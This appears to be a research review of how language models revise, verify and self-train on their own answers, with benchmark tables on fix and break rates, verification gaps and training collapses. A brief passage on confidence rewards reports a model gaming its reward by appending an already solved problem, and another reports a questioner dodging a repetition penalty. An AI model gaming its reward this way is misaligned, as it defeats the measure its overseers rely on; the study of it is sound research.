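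| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | under 1% | 92.7% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, open answers | Mistral Large | 17.0% | 15% | 24% | 25.7% |
| BBEH, open answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| BBEH, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | under 1% | 82.3% |
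| Humanity's Last Exam | Mistral Large | 9.5% | 10% | 63% | 12.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

The paradox appears on the open-answer BBEH problems, where Gemini fixed the smallest share of its errors, but not on SAT, where it fixed all of the few it made. But on each of these tasks, Gemini Pro had the lowest break rate of the five models or tied for the lowest.

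The weakest model, Mistral, benefited most when answers were easy to check. Its accuracy on SAT rose 30 points from 35%. Across the parts of BBEH, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how verifiable each part was.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less convincing evidence of self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it kept only 23% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. A fresh attempt that ignored the first answer might have produced much the same result. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so part of the benefit may come from trying twice.

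They also found that Mistral scored almost nothing in the word game Wordle, both before and after revision, and they interpret this as a lack of basic ability. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse after revision because it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the first one was good.

### Training a model to revise

Training can change how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it replaces right ones with wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that lost 11 points on competition maths when asked to revise. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, on cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. The trained model still changed many right answers to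 wrong ones, and revision lowered its accuracy from 55.4% to 41.2%. In another version, they paired wrong answers with right ones and added examples in which a right answer stayed right. That model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right, so its accuracy stayed at 55.0%.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own outputs. The first stage rewards good second attempts and penalizes first attempts that differ too much from the original model's. This stops the model from learning to improve only its first answer and then repeat it unchanged. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

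| Competition maths | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 41.4% | 24% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 15% | 2% | 64.4% | 86% |

Most of the change came from a lower break rate. If the trained model had kept its new fix rate but still broken 30% of its right answers, revision would have lowered its accuracy by 12 points. On programming problems, where SCoRe trained a different Gemini model, the fix rate improved more, from 17% to 32%.

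SCoRe also outperformed independent sampling with the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers added 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the result does not show that further rounds would help. The model revises without outside feedback when in use, but its training relied on known correct answers.

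### Models that check their work unprompted

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often stop to question a step without being asked. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) investigated why other models rarely do this. He inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own partly written reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in this success rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

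Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced it by 89.3%, so these models could often fix errors they would otherwise have left uncorrected. Adding "Wait" also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

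Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary instruction data he examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contained between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning model reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly about maths and very few of the examples were.

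The 64.5% figure overstates how much ordinary models could gain from this. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the tests don't measure how often models change correct answers to wrong ones.

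Reasoning models also have trouble with later revisions. *RefineBench* (2025) scored answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists, and most models improved little over five rounds. The reasoning models kept reworking points they had already covered. Without seeing the checklist, models in general struggled to work out which items their answers were missing. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy was mostly flat after the first round, whatever the model's size or the prompt.

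The large drops in accuracy seen in 2023 have largely disappeared from tests of newer models. The largest drop that Stav and colleagues found on any logic, reasoning or expert-knowledge test was 1.25 points, compared with 38 points for GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions. The tests and prompts differ, so better models may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. Models tested up to mid-2026 still made needless changes to their answers and stopped improving early.

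### Minimum capability, ceiling or missing information

No single level of base capability separates gains from losses in these experiments. Mistral Large improved on tasks where it started at 10%, 17% and 35%, but got slightly worse on multiple-choice BBEH problems, where it started at 28%. GPT-4 started at 95.5% and lost accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro started at 97% and gained. GPT-4 had few wrong answers left to fix, which helps explain its loss. Llama 2 had many more, since it started at 62%, so its loss required a high break rate (the share of correct answers changed to wrong ones).

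A better way to test for a minimum capability is to supply the missing information and see which models improve. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) told Llama models of three sizes when an answer was wrong, but not where the error was. On the hardest problems in a competition maths set, accuracy rose from 21% to 32% for the 3B model (with about 3 billion weights), from 21% to 38% for the 8B model, and from 51% to 72% for the 70B model. The models fixed 14%, 22% and 43% of their errors, respectively. Larger models therefore fixed a larger share of their errors, contrary to the paradox, but even the smallest fixed some.

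A different revision method raised the 3B model to 49%, while a majority vote over ten answers reached 29%. The small model could fix many of its errors once it knew which answers were wrong. Any capability threshold for intrinsic self-correction on these problems therefore probably depends more on recognising errors than on fixing them.

Models differ more in how well they use other kinds of feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tested how well models use software tools under complex rules and gave them detailed feedback on their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, corrected only 19%. Extended reasoning raised the correction rate of some models but lowered it for others, which persisted with a wrong approach. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models wrote and revised logic programs. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, and the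 stronger reasoning models made much better use of it.

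## How well models of different sizes judge their own answers

Self-correction seems to be limited more by models' ability to recognise errors than by their ability to fix them, so it matters how well they can tell their own right answers from wrong ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues measured this in more than 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They mainly used models trained on general text but not to follow instructions, because instruction training could obscure the effect of size.

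Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. It then judged its own answers by four methods. The one-word verdict was based on the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". For a written verdict, the model justified its judgement in up to 50 words before labelling the answer correct or incorrect. For a written score, it did the same but rated the answer from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compared answers in pairs, and the winners advanced to the next round.

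### The smallest models

Song and colleagues report that three models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a zero or negative generation-verification gap under nearly every method, so filtering their answers did not raise their accuracy. Because all three could solve some of the problems, the researchers concluded that self-improvement requires a minimum level of reasoning and instruction following.

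The detailed GSM8K results support this clearly only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. It solved 11.3% of the problems, and its gap was negative in six of eight settings, which combined the four methods with different cut-offs. Llama-2 7B solved almost the same share, 11.6%, but its gap was positive in seven settings and reached 2.3 percentage points. Qwen-2 0.5B also had a positive gap in seven settings, although it is no larger than Qwen-1.5 0.5B. So neither accuracy nor size alone determines whether a model can usefully judge its own answers.

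The checking method made a large difference. When Qwen-2 0.5B gave one-word verdicts and the system kept each question's highest-rated answers, accuracy rose by up to 4.6 points. Written verdicts added only 0.2 points. The model's probabilities evidently contained information about which answers were right that was missing from its written verdicts, which suggests that difficulty following instructions was part of the problem. The cut-off also mattered, since keeping every answer with a probability of at least 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

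*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also describes a capability threshold, because small models often failed to recognise correct answers. But it cites successful self-improvement in 1.5B and 3B models, and suggests that the result may depend heavily on the task or the model family. Such dependence fits the GSM8K results better than a fixed minimum size does.

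### Gains in larger models

The table shows GSM8K results for the Qwen-1.5 family. Gaps are in percentage points, and the relative gap is the gain as a percentage of the room for improvement.

| Size | Accuracy | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, written verdict | Relative gap, written verdict | Implied *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.07 |
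| 4B | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.10 |
| 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 1.18 |
| 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.08 |
| 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 1.16 |
| 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 21.8 | 1.22 |

One-word verdicts raised the accuracy of the 1.8B model but lowered that of the 14B and 32B models, which solved most of the problems. Written verdicts helped every model from 1.8B upwards. A model of a given size can therefore fail with one method and succeed with another.

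With some methods, especially written scores, the relative gap rose with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Song and colleagues conjecture that this relationship is linear, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The last column gives a rough estimate of how many times as likely each model was to accept a right answer as a wrong one, assuming all questions were equally hard. The ratio rises with model size from 1.00 to 1.22, apart from a dip at 14B, so the larger models were generally better judges, but still poor ones. At a ratio of 1.22, a model that accepts 90% of its right answers also accepts about 74% of its wrong ones.

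### Checking another model's answers

Song and colleagues had models from the same family check one another, to separate the judge's skill from the difficulty of the errors. The gap grew when only the verifier was stronger and shrank when only the generator was, because a stronger generator's errors were harder to spot. A larger model judging itself is a better judge but has harder answers to judge, which helps explain why the absolute gap showed no trend.

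*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 15 mostly newer models. As a verifier, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic mathematical errors, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

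A good verifier can make a weak generator competitive with a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B outscored the 9B version by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

A stronger verifier also has limits, and judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare the answer with their own solution, so they may reject a correct answer if their solution is wrong. On hard maths problems, verifier accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even among models that were much better at solving problems.

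### Reasoning models

The trend with size holds less clearly for reasoning models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers 37 models on nine tasks and finds that self-checking helped very little for Qwen3 and for DeepSeek's reasoning models. It helped the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models more, even though they solved fewer problems.

One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the older models' outputs. Counting phrases cannot show whether the checks caught any errors, so this remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that the trend disappeared in the instruction-trained versions of two Qwen families. The trend did hold in Llama-2's chat models, but they tested only three.

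Reasoning training also made Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but more useful as judges of other families' answers. In general, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own. Checking across families produced the largest gains, but the comparison is uneven because a strong model judging other families often gets answers from weaker models, which contain more errors and more obvious ones.

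Judging their own stories still helps Qwen3 models in creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had the 4B and 8B models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single drafts, and the 8B model gained more than the 4B model at every number of drafts tested.

The researchers then trained models of several sizes, with a frozen copy of each model as its judge. The trained 0.6B model beat its original version in 54.6% of comparisons, and the 14B model did so in 75.2%. But Llama 3.2 3B reached 76.4%, so model family mattered as well as size. The researchers supplied the criteria for a good story, so the judgement did not come entirely from the models.

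### Combining several verifiers

A model may produce right answers but be unable to pick them out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of maths, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was right for 68.4% of questions on average. At least one of the 100 was right for 91.9%, although lucky guesses inflate that figure because three of the tests are multiple choice. When the model selected an answer by checking its own work, it scored about 68.2%, no better than its first attempt.

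Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" differently from *Mind the Gap*. They mean the shortfall from a perfect verifier, so a smaller gap is better. To reduce it, they built Weaver, which combines scores from 33 models. Some are language models acting as judges, and others are reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers.

Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. If verifiers make mistakes independently, two accurate ones will agree more often than two that are guessing. Weaver needs the correct answers to only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how common right answers are.

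Weaver raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote over the 100 answers and 69.1% for an unweighted average of ten leading reward models. It also beat majority voting with smaller models, scoring 70.0% against 57.2% when Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers and no verifier had more than 8 billion parameters. Adding more verifiers brought diminishing returns because they shared some of the same biases.

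Weaver shows that small models can contribute useful judgements even when none is reliable alone. But it uses many separately trained models and a few known answers, so it is not evidence that a model can improve using only its own judgement.

### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues found that the gap fell within two or three rounds of filtering and training, regardless of model size, when Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B gave written verdicts on GSM8K. They also tried one-word verdicts on the 7B model, and the gap was almost gone after one round. The larger models started with more accurate answers but did not keep improving for longer.

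*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes this slowdown mathematically. In its model, improvement comes from the gap between a system's ability to verify answers and its ability to solve problems. Progress slows as the gap shrinks, although the gap may never close completely.

Answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the 7B model was more likely to get a question right in one attempt or a few, but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts, because training had made its rare correct answers rarer.

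Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and otherwise gives the same tempting wrong answer. When it checks its own answers, it accepts the wrong one every time and the right one only half the time. If each round of training makes the model give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the answers it accepted, the share of right answers falls to 11%, then 6%, then 3%. After these three rounds, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts has fallen from 89% to 26%. Average accuracy across all questions can still rise if the model judges its answers to most other questions well.

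Results with other verifiers support this explanation. When Song and colleagues filtered the 7B model's answers, variety fell if they used the 72B model as the judge but not if they used the true solutions. A stronger verifier therefore does not remove the problem if it still approves some wrong answers.

### Sudoku and factual questions

Most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to the 288 small Sudoku puzzles that Song and colleagues used, even though checking that a grid follows the rules is much easier than filling it in. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles before filtering and 25.8% after.

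Large models did not always judge their own Sudoku answers well. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each solved just under 2% of the Sudoku puzzles, but filtering lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised Llama 3.1's by 5.5. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking maths but not Sudoku. If so, the minimum requirement is being able to carry out a particular check, which a larger model is more likely to be able to do but may still be unable to.

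On 3,610 trivia questions, the accuracy of Qwen-2 models rose from 6.5% at 0.5B to 41.5% at 72B, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model that redoes a calculation may avoid its first mistake, but it cannot work out a forgotten name in the same way. If it has learned the wrong name, it will probably both give that name and accept it when checking its answer.

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

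GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither recall nor recognise many facts that rarely appear in public sources, such as old lottery numbers. They could recognise but not recall facts that were somewhat better covered, and could do both with facts that were extensively covered. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not eliminate the difference between recall and recognition.

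If those rates applied to GPT 5.4's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores and did not test whether the model could select the best of its own answers. Its own errors may be harder to reject because they come from the same memory it uses to check them, so the high recognition rates are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia questions. Self-checking could improve factual answers when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it reliably, provided the model does not also believe its own wrong answer.

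## Training a model on answers it has judged itself

In closed-loop self-training, a model receives a set of questions without answers, attempts them, and learns from the attempts it rates best. Its own judgement is the only feedback used to change its weights.

### One round of training

Qi, Baby and colleagues studied this loop in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, mainly with Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who is who from their statements. One round has five steps:

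1. The model writes eight answers to each puzzle.
2. The same model, with a prompt that makes it a critic, judges each answer 16 times.
3. An answer counts as good if at least 60% of the votes call it correct, and as bad if at least 60% call it incorrect. The system discards the rest.
4. The system pairs good answers with bad answers to the same puzzle.
5. A training method called direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its earlier version.

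The next round starts from the trained model. The researchers also tried cut-offs of 50%, 70% and 80% in the third step.

A pair teaches the right lesson if the preferred answer is right and the rejected one is wrong. To see how well the critics could tell the difference, Qi and colleagues gave two models from the Gemma 3 family 50 right and 50 wrong answers each. The 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. The 1B model accepted 16 and 15. On puzzles of the kind used for training, which had two or three people, the 4B model was right 62.0% of the time and the 1B model 20.9%. If all puzzles were equally hard, these figures would produce roughly the following mix in every 100 pairs:

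| Model | Right preferred to wrong | Wrong preferred to right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28 | 19 | 38 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17 | 16 | 4 | 62 |

The 4B model has about nine more helpful pairs than harmful ones, while the 1B model has fewer than two more. Poor judgement accounts for more of this difference than low accuracy does. With the 4B model's acceptance rates, the 1B model would have a surplus of about seven pairs, and with the 1B model's rates, the 4B model would have about two. But 50 answers of each kind is a small sample, and chance could produce a difference as small as 26 against 21.

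### Results for different model sizes

The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. The last column gives accuracy when true answers replaced the critic's votes in training.

| Model | Before | After one round of voting | With feedback and revision | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 5.6 to 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
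| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 38.4 to 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 47.5 to 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The ranges cover the four cut-offs. Only one cut-off improved the 1B model's accuracy, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and the other three lowered it. The 4B model improved with every cut-off. With its best cut-off, the 4B model achieved 62% of the gain that true answers made possible, compared with 13% for the 1B model. The top of each range is optimistic because finding the best cut-off requires true answers, which a closed loop does not have.

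In the revision variant, the critic writes feedback and the model rewrites its answer, for up to four rounds. When the critic rejects one version and accepts the next, the two become a training pair. This brought the 12B model's score within a point of its score when trained with true answers, the only case in which the loop came so close.

Revision worked less well for the 1B model because it spoiled too many right answers. In a check of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision fixed 27 of the 41 wrong answers and broke 12 of the 59 right ones, which raised the number of right answers to 74. Qi and colleagues give no such counts for the 1B model, but they report that it broke nearly as many answers as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles. Even on the easiest puzzles, only about a fifth of its first answers were right, so breaking nearly as many as it fixed would mean that it broke right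 answers at almost four times the rate at which it fixed wrong ones.

### The 30% estimate

From these results, Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs a base accuracy of about 30% on the puzzles before the useful information in its votes outweighs the errors. But they tested no Gemma model between the 1B, at 7.8%, and the 4B, at 31.0%, so a minimum of 10% or 25% would fit the Gemma results equally well.

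Qwen2.5 7B started at 17.3%, well below the estimated minimum of 30%, and still gained two points from answers it had judged itself, which does not fit a strict minimum. It gained 13 points from true answers, so its judgement was probably poor.

The 30% figure is also an average over puzzles with up to eight people, although the models judged and trained on only the smallest puzzles. On the smallest puzzles, the starting accuracies were about 21% for Gemma 1B, 41% for Qwen 7B and 62% for Gemma 4B. Any threshold for the judging step should depend on these figures. On puzzles with six to eight people, Gemma 4B started at only 10.3%, and training on the smallest puzzles raised that to 17.5%.

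*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single self-rewarding update can fail with a probability that stays above a fixed level if the starting model is weak enough. The proof measures weakness by a condition number, a statistical property that doesn't translate into a minimum accuracy. The paper also shows that repeated rounds make the result depend less on the starting model, so one failed round would not prove that a model is below a permanent threshold.

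### Gains in small models

Other methods have produced large gains in models with 1.5 to 4 billion weights. Some use confidence instead of votes. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which scores an answer by how far these probabilities are, on average, from being equal for all tokens. The method samples several answers to each problem and uses reinforcement learning to make the more confident ones more likely. The table shows percentage accuracy on school maths problems.

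| Model | Before | After Intuitor | After training with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1 | 92.3 | 91.7 |

The 1.5B model's rise from almost zero may not rule out a substantial minimum accuracy, because most of the 71-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the chat format. This was a base model, without training in conversation, and it at first produced repetitive nonsense when the questions came in that format. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning that used a different format, Intuitor raised its accuracy only from 29.7% to 31.0%.

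The base version of Llama 3.2 3B also started near zero, and Intuitor did not improve it. Zhao and colleagues suspect the model was too unfamiliar with the chat format for training to get started. The instruction-trained version rose from 68.8% to 72.3%. A score near zero therefore does not show whether a model is ready to improve.

A model can also write its own questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. One copy, the proposer, writes a question, and another, the solver, answers it several times. The solver earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The proposer earns a reward if some but not all of the answers agree, which favours questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

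With this method, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control experiment rewarded answers only for having the right format, and accuracy still rose to 82.6% and 55.3%. Learning the format could therefore explain about a fifth of the gain in multiplication and 70% of the gain in linear equations. A coding version raised a related model from 32.0% to 39.1%, but it used a program to run tests that the model had written, so the training did not rely on the model alone.

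R-Zero, a 2025 system, similarly pairs a questioner with a solver. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on two small base models and averaged their scores on seven maths tests. At its best, R-Zero raised Qwen3 4B from 46.2% to 49.1% and OctoThinker 3B, a model derived from Llama, from 24.9% to 28.3%. Small models can gain from their own judgement, but these gains are much smaller than Intuitor's largest.

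### Plateaus and collapses

The gains rarely lasted. When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3 4B for ten rounds, the score peaked in round three and then fell to 34.6%, almost 12 points below where it had started.

They found two causes in the questions. The first was that many had no proper answer because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judged 76.5% of the questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. Unlike loops that retrain on everything they generate, R-Zero selects its training data, but its selection made this problem worse. It keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, and only 28% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. This is probably because the solver's answers to easy, well-posed questions nearly all agree, so R-Zero drops those questions, while ambiguous questions divide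 the answers and are more likely to be kept.

To test whether the invalid questions caused harm, the researchers trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired questions scored 49.9%, and the copy trained on the invalid ones scored 46.5%.

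The second cause was repetition. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the questioner could avoid the penalty by changing the names and numbers in the same problem. The five most common question types made up 17% of the training data in round one and 69% in round five. By round ten, the most common answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was learning almost entirely from wrong answers.

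Li and colleagues prevented the collapse with R-Quest, which trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to detect repeated questions. The model scored 51.9% in round ten. But it relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the labels used in its initial training to recognise invalid questions. The improvement also levelled off, with the best score in the first five rounds already at 51.6%.

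Rewarding a model for confidence can fail faster. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scoring copy along with the model prevented this in their tests.

Another reward favoured low entropy, meaning probability concentrated on a few possible tokens. With this reward, the 1.5B model ended up repeating a single character whatever the question. Rewarding answers for their total probability made them ever shorter, because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging the score over the tokens made them too long. Intuitor was more stable, but training the 7B model with the original settings broke down, and the researchers had to change the prompt and the training settings.

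Researchers are still working on how to make such gains last. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses only some of the confidence information and reports 4.71% higher accuracy than the best version of Intuitor on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model.

The Knights and Knaves loop levelled off without collapsing. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. Each gain was about three-tenths of the one before, and if that pattern continued, accuracy would never exceed 45%. Even these figures depend on choosing the best cut-off in each round, and in the third round the other three cut-offs lowered accuracy. Using slightly harder puzzles in the second round gave 44.8%, while using true answers in the second round gave 53.2%.

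Larger models may keep improving for longer in some loops. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools on tasks they generate themselves, reports that smaller models levelled off within a few rounds while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. It does not fully analyse the variation between runs. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), search agents with 3 billion and 7 billion weights both made most of their gains within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little.

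A counterexample is *MM-Zero* (2026), in which an 8B model that handles images and text was still improving after five rounds. Its score on visual maths rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over the first three rounds, and its average accuracy reached 56.6% in the fifth. R-Zero's decline began only after round three, so five rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse.

An outside judge doesn't always prevent a decline either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model whose programming performance rose and then collapsed even though a program graded its answers. The paper attributes the collapse to rewards that narrowed the model's behavior.

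### The sharpening account

Training a model on answers it chose itself adds no new facts about the questions, so something else must explain the gains. Qi and colleagues adopt the sharpening account from earlier theoretical work. On this account, the model can already produce the right answer some of the time, and training makes it more likely to give the answers it already favours. Accuracy rises if those answers are usually right.

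Base accuracy alone cannot predict the result of sharpening. For example, two hypothetical models both score 30% on the same ten questions. The first answers each question correctly 30% of the time and divides the rest equally among seven wrong answers. The right answer is always its most common one, so perfect sharpening would raise its score to 100%. The second model always gets three questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other seven, so sharpening would leave its score at 30%.

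If the account is right, training should improve a model's first attempt much more than its best result over many attempts. Qi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, using the puzzles and 500 competition maths problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Rounds of training | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, any of 32 attempts | Maths, one attempt | Maths, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
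| 0 | 31.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| 1 | 40.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

The model's first-attempt accuracy on the puzzles rose by 13 points, while the share it solved within 32 attempts barely changed. It could already find a right answer to 78% of the puzzles, but it did not judge its answers well enough to learn to solve most of the remaining ones on the first attempt.

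*How Far Can an Open Base Model Self-Improve?* (Usman, 2026), a self-published set of experiments, found a similar pattern when a Python interpreter judged the answers. Qwen2.5 14B solved 26.8% of programming problems in one attempt and 76.8% when given eight attempts. After training on pairs of its own broken and working programs, it solved 80% in one attempt. On a 3B model, three rounds of the same method produced no cumulative gain.

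Sharpening is also consistent with R-Zero's collapse, because once a model's most common answers are mostly wrong, making them more common lowers its accuracy. If this account is right, the gains still help a user who asks only once, since the first answer is better. But there is a limit to what a closed loop can reach, unless training also helps the model find answers it could not find before.

### Self-distillation with outside feedback

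One way past that ceiling is to give the model new information, then train it to perform as well without that information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The new information is outside feedback, such as an error message from a program, so this is not closed-loop self-training. But the model itself works out what the feedback implies for its answer.

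SDPO uses one model in two roles. As the student, it answers a question. The system then adds the feedback to the prompt, and the same model becomes the teacher. The teacher does not write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer token by token and calculates how likely each possible token would have been if the model had known about the feedback. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For each token,

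credit = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its code includes *n*, and the feedback is to leave *n* out. Suppose the student gives the faulty "+ 1" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The credit is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes that token less likely. If the student and teacher give a token the same probability, its credit is zero.

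The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same credit. If all the answers fail, the model learns nothing. With SDPO, the model can still learn from the error messages. On recent programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3 8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final score.

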